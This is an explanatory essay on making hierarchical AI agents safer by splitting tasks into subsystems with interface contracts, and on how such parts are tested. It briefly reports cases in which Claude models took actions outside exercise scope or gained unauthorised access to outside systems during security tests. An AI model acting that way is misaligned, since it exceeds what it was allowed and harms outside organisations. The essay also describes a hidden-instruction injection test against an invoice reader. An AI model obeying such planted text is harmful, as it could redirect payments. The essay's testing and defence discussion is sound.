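# Building AI agents from separately tested and isolated subsystems

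## What a hierarchical agent is, and the argument for making it safe part by part

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web search, a database or a bank's payment service. A hierarchical agent divides that work among several models and programs. The agent at the top, called the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. A subagent receives a piece of the task from another agent and reports back to it, and may hand parts of its piece to subagents of its own. Most hierarchies also contain parts that aren't agents, such as a store of notes or a program that checks the format of a message. A subsystem is any part of the whole, agent or not, that has its own role and its own interface, meaning the inputs it takes and the outputs it gives.

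Developers have mostly built such hierarchies to get more done. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a research assistant in which one large model directs several smaller ones. On the company's internal test, this system beat the large model working alone by 90.2 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the system's ability to use more computation on a question. Such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat. By February 2026, programmers could use the same pattern in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, where a lead agent could delegate research, debugging and building to other agents working in parallel, as Osmani reported in *Claude Code Swarms* (2026).

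The proposal is to use the same structure for safety as well. If an agent already consists of parts, developers can test each part separately, isolate one that performs badly or behaves worryingly, repair or replace it, and keep the rest running.

### One request, down the hierarchy and back up

In a simple hypothetical example, a firm wants an agent to pay its invoices. The agent consists of an orchestrator and three subsystems below it.

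| Subsystem | Receives | Returns | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | A clerk's request, and the results from the other three | Assignments on the way down, a report at the end | The inbox and the other three subsystems |
| Reader | One invoice file | Supplier, invoice number, order number, amount, bank account | That file only |
| Checker | The reader's fields | "Match", or a list of differences | The firm's orders and supplier records, without the power to change them |
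| Payer | An amount, a bank account and an invoice number | The bank's confirmation, or an error | The firm's bank account |

A clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices due that week. The orchestrator finds three in the inbox and sends them to the reader one at a time, with a note on which fields to return. For one of them, from a furniture supplier, the reader returns an amount of €4,300. The orchestrator passes the fields to the checker, which looks up the order, finds an agreed price of €4,000 and returns the difference. The orchestrator holds that invoice back. The other two match their orders, so the orchestrator sends their amounts and account numbers to the payer. The payer instructs the bank and returns two confirmation numbers. The clerk receives a report that two invoices were paid and one was held because it was €300 over the agreed price.

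Real hierarchies loop more than this. In Anthropic's research assistant, the lead agent makes a plan, saves it to a memory store in case the session grows longer than the model can read at once, and starts several subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, refines its next search and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether it needs another round, and at the end a separate citation agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources. The lead agent's instructions to the subagents have to be fairly detailed. When it wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

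A trace is the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run. For the clerk's request, it would hold the three files, the fields the reader returned for each, the checker's answers, the payer's instructions to the bank and everything the orchestrator wrote in between. When users reported that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, picked poor sources or run into broken tools. They found out by adding full tracing to the live product. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), a book chapter on reliability, recommends that the log also include the versions of the tools and policies in force, so that an investigator can replay a run as well as read it.

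### From robot layers to role architectures

Robotics had a version of the proposal in the mid-1980s. The dominant view among AI researchers at the time, as Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), was that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts, for sensing, planning and execution. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, pointed out that nobody can run such a robot until every part exists, and that a later change to one part must either leave its interfaces alone or spread to the neighbouring parts. So he divided the control system into layers by behaviour instead. The lowest layer only keeps the robot from touching things. The layer above makes it wander, the next sends it towards distant places that look reachable, and further layers would build maps, recognise objects and make plans.

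The order of work matters here. Brooks built the lowest layer as a complete control system, debugged it thoroughly and never altered it again. He then added the wandering layer, which can read the lower layer's data and replace some of its signals while the lower layer keeps running. If an upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower ones still steer the robot, though less cleverly. A physical robot, about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonar sensors, ran for some hours around a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, though Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. The exploring layer was still incomplete and used a sonar routine in place of its unfinished stereo vision. Sonar errors sometimes gave the robot a goal on the far side of a wall. It would then stop short of the wall, and a separate module would detect that the robot was idle and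 start a new search for open space.

Unlike the invoice agent, which sends everything through its orchestrator, that robot has no central control module, and Brooks counted this among the design's key ideas. The hope in both designs is that engineers can establish trust in a simple part first and still rely on it when something more ambitious fails.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made a broader case for building advanced AI out of parts. It described a pool of AI services, whereas much earlier writing on AI risk had pictured a single, very capable agent with goals of its own. Each service, such as translation or aircraft design, does a bounded task with bounded time and resources, and calls on narrower services as it needs them, much as ordinary software does. Developers can test the components as well as the assembled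 system, and can reuse a stable, well-tested component in a new product.

One of Drexler's reasons for testing parts alone is specific to AI, because an agent with large goals of its own may have an incentive to deceive the people who test it. When a model that predicts which outcomes people would approve of is tested alone, a wrong prediction is simply an error, but inside such an agent it could also be an attempt to deceive. Drexler also lists controls that work without any understanding of a model's insides: limits on the information that goes in, on the size of the model, and on what it retains from one run to the next. He acknowledges that none of this solves the problem of controlling powerful agents, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services coupled together might start to behave like an agent nobody intended.

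Once a single general language model could translate, write code and plan, it was less clear why an agent should be built from separate parts. *Role Architectures*, an essay that Drexler published in spring 2023, argues that general models make those parts cheap to build. Two similar roles may need only different prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do. Where roles differ enough to need fine-tuning (extra training for one purpose), developers can spread the cost over many copies. A cross-check that once required a paid employee now takes computing time instead.

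*Role Architectures* also lowers the standard each part has to meet. Making a public chatbot behave well under all possible circumstances looks hard, so the essay asks for acceptable behaviour in particular roles, with set inputs and a set range of actions. Each task is an episode that starts afresh from the same fixed model. Some tasks need lasting memory, which breaks the independence of episodes, so the essay asks that people be able to read and audit what the memory holds. It assumes models that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes. No single proposal, evaluation or action should therefore carry high stakes, and plans should proceed in small steps that people can review and revise. Some roles propose plans and others evaluate them, but a human chooses between them.

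AutoGPT, a program in which a language model prompts itself in a loop, became very popular in spring 2023. A small field of safety work on related designs already existed, notably Drexler's arguments from 2022, and in 2023 one advocate grouped these designs under the name "safety-first cognitive architectures". These are sets of specialised, interlinked systems (AI models, ordinary software, sometimes people) that act intelligently as a whole and that designers build for safety from the start. The argument for them was that people can inspect and control the information passing between the parts. If one part sets goals, another judges plans and a third carries them out, and they all exchange readable text, then a person can see what the system is about to do, freeze it and edit the plan. Developers can also inspect or withhold memory kept in an external store. The same advocate acknowledged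 that the reasoning inside each model remained opaque and that the popular agents of the time barely separated planning from execution.

Of the recent statements of this idea, Nowaczyk's chapter comes closest to the full proposal. Nowaczyk treats reliability as primarily a property of the architecture. Separate components confine faults, and they let developers strengthen a verifier without disturbing the planner, or restart or replace a faulty agent without losing the whole system's progress. The chapter's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When an overheating alert arrives, a planner (often a generative model) suggests a cause and a remedy, a verifier compares both with known failures and rules, and a gateway runs a simulation before any action is taken on the vehicle. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervisor component authorises a reversible cut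 in power. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a human.

### Four different things that go by the name of subsystem

Brooks's layers were small programs, Drexler's services were mostly separate systems, and the roles in 2023 agents could be one model given several prompts. People call all of these components or subsystems, and the invoice agent could contain every kind. A safety argument that holds for one kind may not hold for another.

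The payer might be a separate, ordinary program with no AI model in it that takes an amount and an account number and sends the bank a payment request. A developer can read its code line by line, test it against a dummy bank, and stop it by revoking one password.

The reader might be a separately trained model with its own weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a deployed product in which classifiers, AI systems separate from the main model, look for possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier triggers, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5, and the product informs the user. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepts that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Because such a classifier has its own weights,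 its developers can in principle retrain it without changing the main model.

The checker might be the same model as the orchestrator with a different prompt. The two would run as separate sessions, see different documents and hold different permissions, so an operator could disconnect one without the other. But they would share all their weights, so if training left the model prone to confuse a decimal comma with a thousands separator, both would have that weakness, and updating the model would change both.

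The last candidate for a subsystem is a region inside a single network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a gating function switches on only some regions, called "experts", for each input. Drexler notes that this can multiply a model's capacity by 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. These regions barely fit the definition of a subsystem as a part with its own role and interface, even though they look like modules on a diagram. Training determines what each one does, and nobody has written down its interface. The regions exchange long lists of numbers rather than the human-readable messages that subagents exchange. Switching one off changes everything the network computes after that point.

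Subsystems may be separated by code, weights, permissions or only a paragraph of instructions. The type of separation matters for safety because it determines whether testing one subsystem alone is informative, whether two subsystems are likely to share a weakness, and whether repairing one leaves the other unchanged.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets the proposal out as a chain of numbered steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

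1. Developers can split the task into subsystems with narrow, stated interfaces.
2. They can test each subsystem well enough for its role.
3. The results of those tests support a conclusion about the whole.
4. When the agent fails, an investigator can trace the failure to the responsible subsystem.
5. An operator can isolate and correct that subsystem while the rest works on.

Conclusion: developers can make such an agent safer than a single agent of equal ability.

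Splitting the invoice agent's task lets the reader work without knowing the firm's bank balance, and the payer work without seeing an invoice file. It also lets someone write down what passes between them, in what engineers call an interface contract. "Well enough for its role" allows different standards for different parts. A developer might accept a reader that gets one amount in a thousand wrong, because a checker comes after it, but would want far fewer errors from the payer.

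The third premise is that facts about the subsystems help us draw conclusions about the whole agent, a step called composition. Suppose the firm knows the reader's error rate and the share of wrong amounts that the checker catches. According to the premise, these two figures help the firm estimate how often the assembled agent will pay a bill it should not have paid.

Tracing and isolation are used after something goes wrong. Say the furniture supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the agent starts to pay the wrong amounts. The trace shows that the reader is returning the net price instead of the total. The operator isolates the reader, which means limiting what it can reach or influence. For two days, until a corrected reader is ready, a clerk types in the fields by hand while the checker and the payer keep working as before.

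The conclusion compares the hierarchy with a single model that has access to the invoice files, the order records and the bank, and that pays as many invoices as the hierarchy does, just as accurately. Any outsider who can send an invoice can put text directly into this model, which can also move money, and there is no message between reading and paying for anyone to inspect. The comparison specifies "equal ability" because anyone can make an agent safer by making it less useful, for example by taking away its access to the bank.

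The premises about splitting, testing and composition give a developer grounds for confidence in the agent before it handles real money. Tracing and isolation, which also depend on the split, limit the damage if that confidence was misplaced. Even if a firm's tests turned out to be a poor guide to the whole agent's behavior, the firm could still have a reason to build it in pieces, provided its staff could find the faulty piece and withdraw it before much money had left the account.

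## Where a task can be split, and where it cannot

The invoice task is easy to split because little has to pass between its pieces. The reader may need many steps to make out a smudged total, but the checker receives only five fields. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls systems of this kind nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. Over a short period, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the rest, and over a longer one it responds only to their combined effect. Simon's definition of a hierarchy also covers cells, business firms and books, and it doesn't require one part to give orders to another.

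The argument's first premise is that developers can split the task into subsystems with narrow, stated interfaces. How far this is true depends on the task, and for some tasks it is plainly false.

### Stable pieces and hidden decisions

Simon explained the value of such a structure with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

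Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Each interruption loses him about 100 parts' work. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies (100 small, 10 large and the watch itself), but he has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of completing each at the first attempt, and an interruption loses him only about five parts' work. Simon multiplied the three ratios, 1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99^10/0.99^1000, and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

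That ratio somewhat overstates Tempus's disadvantage, because it counts five parts per attempt for Hora when nine attempts in ten use all ten. The expected number of additions needed to get n in a row without interruption is (0.99^−n − 1)/0.01. This gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 subassemblies together, so the ratio is nearer 2,000. Simon wanted to explain why evolution produces hierarchies and didn't take the number itself seriously.

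Hora's advantage depends on finished subassemblies staying finished. The fields extracted from an invoice remain valid even if the payment subsystem crashes an hour later. But when two agents edit the same program, a change by one can undo work the other had completed.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) argued that designers should decide where to split a system by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then building each module to hide one of them from the other modules. Software engineers call this information hiding. Parnas thought the more obvious method, drawing a flowchart of the work and turning every step into a module, was almost always a mistake.

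The invoice agent follows this rule even though reading, checking and paying are steps in a flowchart, because each subsystem also hides a decision. Only the reader depends on how suppliers lay out their invoices, only the checker depends on where the firm stores its orders, and only the payer depends on which bank the firm uses. If a designer also split the reading between one subagent that finds the boxes on the page and another that interprets the numbers in them, both would depend on the layout, and a supplier's redesign could break both.

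### A contract for the invoice reader

A developer can change a hidden decision safely only if it is clear what has to stay the same. An interface contract records this. It states what a subsystem may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. The invoice reader's contract might let it assume that:

- the file holds exactly one invoice, of at most ten pages, in English, French or German;
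- the invoice shows an order number and a single total in euros.

In return, the reader would have to guarantee that:

- it returns the supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and bank account, and nothing else;
- the amount is the total due including tax, with a full stop before the cents;
- a missing or illegible field comes back as "unreadable", never as a guess;
- a file that breaks an assumption comes back as "refused", with no fields at all;
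- instructions in the text of an invoice have no effect on what the reader does;
- on files that meet the assumptions, the amount is wrong at most once in a thousand.

A short program can enforce the number of fields and the position of the full stop. It can't easily check whether €3,400.00 is the total or the price before tax, and an invoice reader that confuses the two breaks the contract while its output looks normal. The error rate is even harder to check, because developers can only estimate it from a sample of invoices, and the estimate is good only while new invoices resemble the sample. Most of the important terms in a language model's contract are similarly hard to check.

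### Thirteen million lines of proof

In mathematics, a computer can check the whole guarantee. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those a human author would skip. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of agents formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of the main community library they built on, and the finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans gave occasional instructions about priorities. The only mathematics these humans wrote, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's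 Last Theorem in Lean*, was the one-line statement of the goal.

The early attempts failed. The agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform for shared formalisation. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the platform's design.

The platform's core is a shared graph of statements. An agent with a hard theorem to prove can write a proof that assumes several smaller theorems, even if nobody has proved them yet. Lean checks that the hard theorem follows from the smaller ones, which then appear in the graph as open tasks. Another agent can take one up without compiling the hard theorem. Once all the smaller theorems have proofs, the platform marks the hard theorem as proved. An agent can split a smaller theorem in the same way, for as many levels as needed.

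Prove2Me also keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof. When several agents edit the same files, their changes interfere, and Lean has to recompile everything that depends on a changed file, even if only the inside of a proof changed. On Prove2Me, other proofs depend only on the statement, which nobody can alter after publication. This is a very strict form of information hiding, with the proof as the hidden decision. It also gives the agents Hora's advantage, because a theorem that one agent has proved stays proved whatever the others do.

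A Lean statement has three properties that the reader's five fields lack. First, it is an exact contract. Its hypotheses are the assumptions, and its conclusion is the guarantee, which covers every case that meets those assumptions. Second, Lean checks the proof, so nobody needs to trust the agent that wrote it. Third, the pieces combine without any new source of error, because a theorem that follows from two proved theorems is also true.

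Lean can't check, however, whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements were judged faithful to the original mathematics. In one project on their platform, an agent built part of a proof on a statement that lacked a boundary condition before a second agent disproved the statement. During the Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. A bad intermediate statement wastes effort, but it can't make Lean accept a false final theorem. People therefore only need to check the goal, the definitions it uses and perhaps a few milestones. For Fermat, a separate program confirmed that the goal matched the community library's statement of the theorem.

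The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let the security firm pass off a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as genuine. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had checked its proof with two independent checkers as well as Lean.

The agents also didn't have to work out by themselves all the places where the proof could be split. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument by three other mathematicians. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that a team of 1,000 agents repeated the proof in November without Prove2Me, but it too started with a list of 60 statements to prove.

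### What dividing the work costs

Most of the work that firms want agents to do comes with neither a blueprint nor a perfect checker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison so far of single agents and teams of agents on such work. The researchers tested a single agent and four ways of organising a team, running 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement with nine models from three companies. They kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the computing budgets, so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work.

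| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns per task | Error amplification in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds until they agree | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 27.7 | 4.4 |
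| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus direct messages between subagents | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The factor of 17.2 in the last column is an estimate, from the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of their tasks and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2, and Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Once their statistical model included the other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant direct effect on success. The ranking still supports a modest point in favour of hierarchies: an orchestrator that checks results before combining them stops more errors than a step that only joins them.

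Whether a team did better than a single agent depended heavily on the task. These are the averages for the centralised arrangement, which is closest to the invoice agent.

| Task set | Single agent's success | With an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
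| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The traces explain the extremes. In a financial task, one subagent could read a company's official filings, a second regulatory news and a third information about operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent was assigned to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. All four team arrangements did worse than the single agent on the Minecraft tasks, by 39 to 70 per cent. The two task sets had nearly the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so harder tasks aren't necessarily harder to split.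 The important difference seems to be whether each step has to wait for the one before.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time, and tend to hurt above that. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 validation cases, but the underlying interaction is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six task sets. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the rule "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

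The gains predicted by the 45 per cent rule did not appear in a new setting. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator and two subagents, one to operate the database and one to advise on company policy. With the main simulated customer, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic validity checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the average loss was 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. When they removed the team's spending limit, it matched the single agent at best and used 5.5 times as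 many tokens.

One of their measures, the number of wrongful writes, is close to a measure of safety. It counts changes to the database that the correct solution doesn't contain, and using a team of agents didn't measurably reduce them. This is discouraging for anyone who expects division of labour alone to prevent harmful actions. But the policy adviser in this team gave advice only when the orchestrator asked, and the database agent was instructed to carry out writes without vetoing them. Yang and Shi designed a version in which a checker could block an action, as the invoice agent's checker can in effect, but they didn't evaluate it here.

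The interface between their agents was also badly specified. The orchestrator wrote orders for the database agent without seeing the definitions of the database tools. As a result, 13 per cent of its write orders named a tool that didn't exist, 19 per cent used argument names the tool didn't accept, and the database agent refused or diverted 41 per cent. It carried out only a quarter exactly as written. When Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the definitions, that share rose to 72 per cent in a small trial of 18 orders, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. So some unknown part of the 28 points was lost because the orchestrator lacked the definitions, and the rest because the system divided a conversation in which almost everything depends on what the customer has just said.

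Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams amplify the abilities of a capable model but can't make up for a weak one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak agents gain most from working in teams. The teams in that study also didn't become more consistent from one run to the next, which is a serious defect if someone has to vouch for the system. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. For building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with more.

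By contrast, *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains that continue up to 128 agents. Its agents have no assigned jobs. They publish findings to a shared store and build on the ones they find useful. The paper attributes the losses in earlier systems to agents having to read an unlimited amount of one another's output. If that is right, much of the measured loss comes from wide interfaces between agents rather than from splitting the task, and narrower interfaces could recover some of it. But a design without assigned jobs also lacks the fixed roles that the safety argument relies on.

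### Faults that cross the boundaries

An engineer with several years' experience building systems out of language models objects that the components of these systems don't confine faults the way ordinary software modules do. Many programming frameworks treat the prompt, the tools and the model as separate reusable parts, which makes sense only if a developer can trace a failure to one part and change it without touching the others. In this engineer's experience, a system that did badly at a task often needed changes to all three together. When an answer is wrong, it may be impossible to say whether the prompt or the model was at fault, because a better version of either would have fixed it.

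The same engineer also gives most of the reply, which is to divide the system by task. A program that answers questions from a document collection might have one subsystem that rewrites the user's question as search queries, a second that finds documents and a third that writes the answer. Each has defined inputs and outputs and its own standard of success. A developer may not know whether the prompt caused a bad answer, but can usually see that the search returned the wrong document. Fixing the search might require changing the prompt, the model and the search tool all at once, but the other two subsystems can stay as they are as long as the search subsystem then meets its standard.

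On this view, a sound unit is the whole invoice reader rather than its prompt. The objection therefore rules out one way of drawing the boundaries but doesn't refute the premise. Even when tasks divide neatly, an update to a shared model still changes every subsystem that runs on it. The best boundaries also change as models improve, because developers find it worthwhile to merge subtasks they once kept apart, and the merged part then needs a new contract and new tests. Finally, some failures can't be confined to one subsystem by any choice of boundaries, because they arise from the interaction between parts that each do their own job correctly.

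### The case for one undivided model

A more radical objection is that nobody will use this design. A single agent keeps its whole history in view, while a team has to condense that history into messages and loses information each time. Developers can also train one model on the final result of a task, so that it learns whichever intermediate steps work best, including steps no designer would have written into a contract. If the undivided agent is more accurate and cheaper, firms will choose it. The 45 per cent rule, if it holds, also supports this objection, since better models bring more tasks above the threshold.

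*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) shows that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a multi-agent system's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. Once the library grows past a certain size, however, the agent starts to choose the wrong skill, especially when several skills are similar. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps, which is some evidence that large tasks need hierarchy in some form. But skills inside a single agent share its permissions and everything it has read, so this kind of hierarchy doesn't provide the isolation that the safety argument needs.

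The objection is strongest where splitting a task reduces performance most. The argument for building agents from parts compares a hierarchy with a single agent of equal ability. On the Minecraft tasks, a single agent would have to fail half the jobs it now completes to match the hierarchy, and no firm would accept that loss for a tidier structure. Splitting the work caused no loss in financial analysis. In software repair it lost about one solved problem in thirty, which a firm might well accept for the ability to inspect what passes between the parts.

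A firm can also split off only part of a task. One model could read the invoices, look up the orders and decide what to pay, with full context, while a separate program makes the payments and rejects any account missing from the firm's supplier records. Very little information has to pass between them, so the model loses almost nothing from the separation. The firm can't test the reading and checking separately, but the program that moves the money stays small enough to read line by line.

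## What testing one subsystem can show

Splitting a task gives developers pieces they can test before the rest of the agent exists. The argument's second premise is that they can test each piece well enough for its role. This is realistic for the invoice reader, which is allowed to get one amount in a thousand wrong. If failures must be a million times rarer, testing alone can't show that they are. Even a modest claim about the error rate can be unreliable if the model behaves better in tests than at work.

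### Testing the invoice reader by itself

A subsystem test replaces everything except the part under test with fixed or simulated inputs. The developer first fixes the interface contract. The developer must also fix the exact model version and prompt, because changing either creates an untested subsystem.

Next, the developer builds stand-ins, called test doubles, for the neighbouring subsystems. The reader's only neighbour is the orchestrator, so a short script can replace it by sending a file and the usual note on which fields to return. The payer would need a dummy bank. *Component Design*, a guide from the AI Alliance (a coalition of technology companies and universities), recommends making some stand-ins return unacceptable answers to show how the tested subsystem handles them. It also reports that Netflix engineers, when testing their recommendation system, couldn't make every stand-in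 return one fixed answer and instead kept the answers within defined classes.

A stand-in also has to cut the subsystem off from the system it replaces. A dummy bank, for example, should not pass requests on to the real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

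The developer then draws a random sample of invoices, with each kind in the proportion the firm expects. If a fifth of the firm's invoices arrive as phone photographs, about a fifth of the sample should be photographs. Engineers call this pattern of expected use the operational profile.

A separate set of deliberately faulty inputs tests the rest of the contract. For example, the reader should refuse a file with two invoices, return "unreadable" for a total hidden by a coffee stain, and ignore a line of white text that tells it to change the bank account. The developer can use HAZOP, an established method for finding hazards, to add more cases by asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes adding phrases such as "is a lie" for AI. The developer has to score these cases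 separately because they are far more common in the test than in the firm's post.

Scoring requires an answer key, which for invoices people usually make by reading the totals themselves. If they make the same mistake as the invoice-reading subsystem, such as taking a net price for a total, the test counts a wrong answer as right.

Finally, the developer repeats the runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise 43 times, and in nine of them the model took actions outside the exercise's intended scope, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would miss the problem about four times in five, and a tester would need 13 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

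A system test, by contrast, gives the assembled agent complete requests and judges the final result. The two kinds of test find different faults.

| Fault | Test of the reader alone | Test of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| The reader returns the net price for one supplier's layout | Finds it, if the sample includes that layout | Can miss it, because the checker reports a difference and the orchestrator holds the invoice |
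| The reader obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice | Finds it, if a test invoice contains one | Can miss it, if another part happens to block the result |
| The reader returns "unreadable" and the orchestrator fills in a guess | Can't find it, because the reader did its job | Finds it, if a request includes an illegible invoice |
| The orchestrator puts two invoices in one file | Shows only whether the reader refuses such a file | Finds it, if a request leads the orchestrator to do this |

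A test of the whole system can miss a weak part when a good one compensates for it. It also makes a particular error harder to study, since a real neighbouring part may rarely produce that error, whereas a stand-in can produce it every time. The AI Alliance recommends integration tests as an intermediate stage, in which a part works with its real neighbours. Its final acceptance tests use no stand-ins.

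### What 3,000 clean invoices prove

Suppose the reader gets every amount right on 3,000 randomly drawn invoices. If the invoices are independent trials and its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

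For 3,000 invoices, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000, which is just enough to support the rate in the reader's contract. A firm that handles 10,000 invoices a day could still see ten wrong amounts a day. The true rate may be much lower, but this test can't show that. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of invoices tested, so the developer would need to test about 4,700 invoices with no further errors to support the same claim.

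The formula is easy to misuse. Ten runs on each of 300 invoices don't amount to 3,000 independent trials, because if the reader misreads a layout once, it will probably misread it again. If the developer corrects the prompt after an error, the count has to start again with new invoices, because the new prompt was written to get the old ones right.

Bloomfield and Rushby also show how little a clean run proves. If a system has worked for n hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the odds that it will work for another n hours without failure are about even. By the same reasoning, a reader that has read 3,000 invoices without an error has about an even chance of reading the next 3,000 without an error, and this firm receives that many in less than a third of a day.

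### Failures too rare to test for

Software that flies an aircraft has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

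Fixing each fault as it appears would also take too long to reach the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from such fixes using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes. But the later faults appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

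Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is software that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one. The expected test time is RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is how often inputs arrive in use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. If inputs arrive once a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls from a million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use for aircraft, whose control software receives ten or more inputs a second. They also warned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to test per input.

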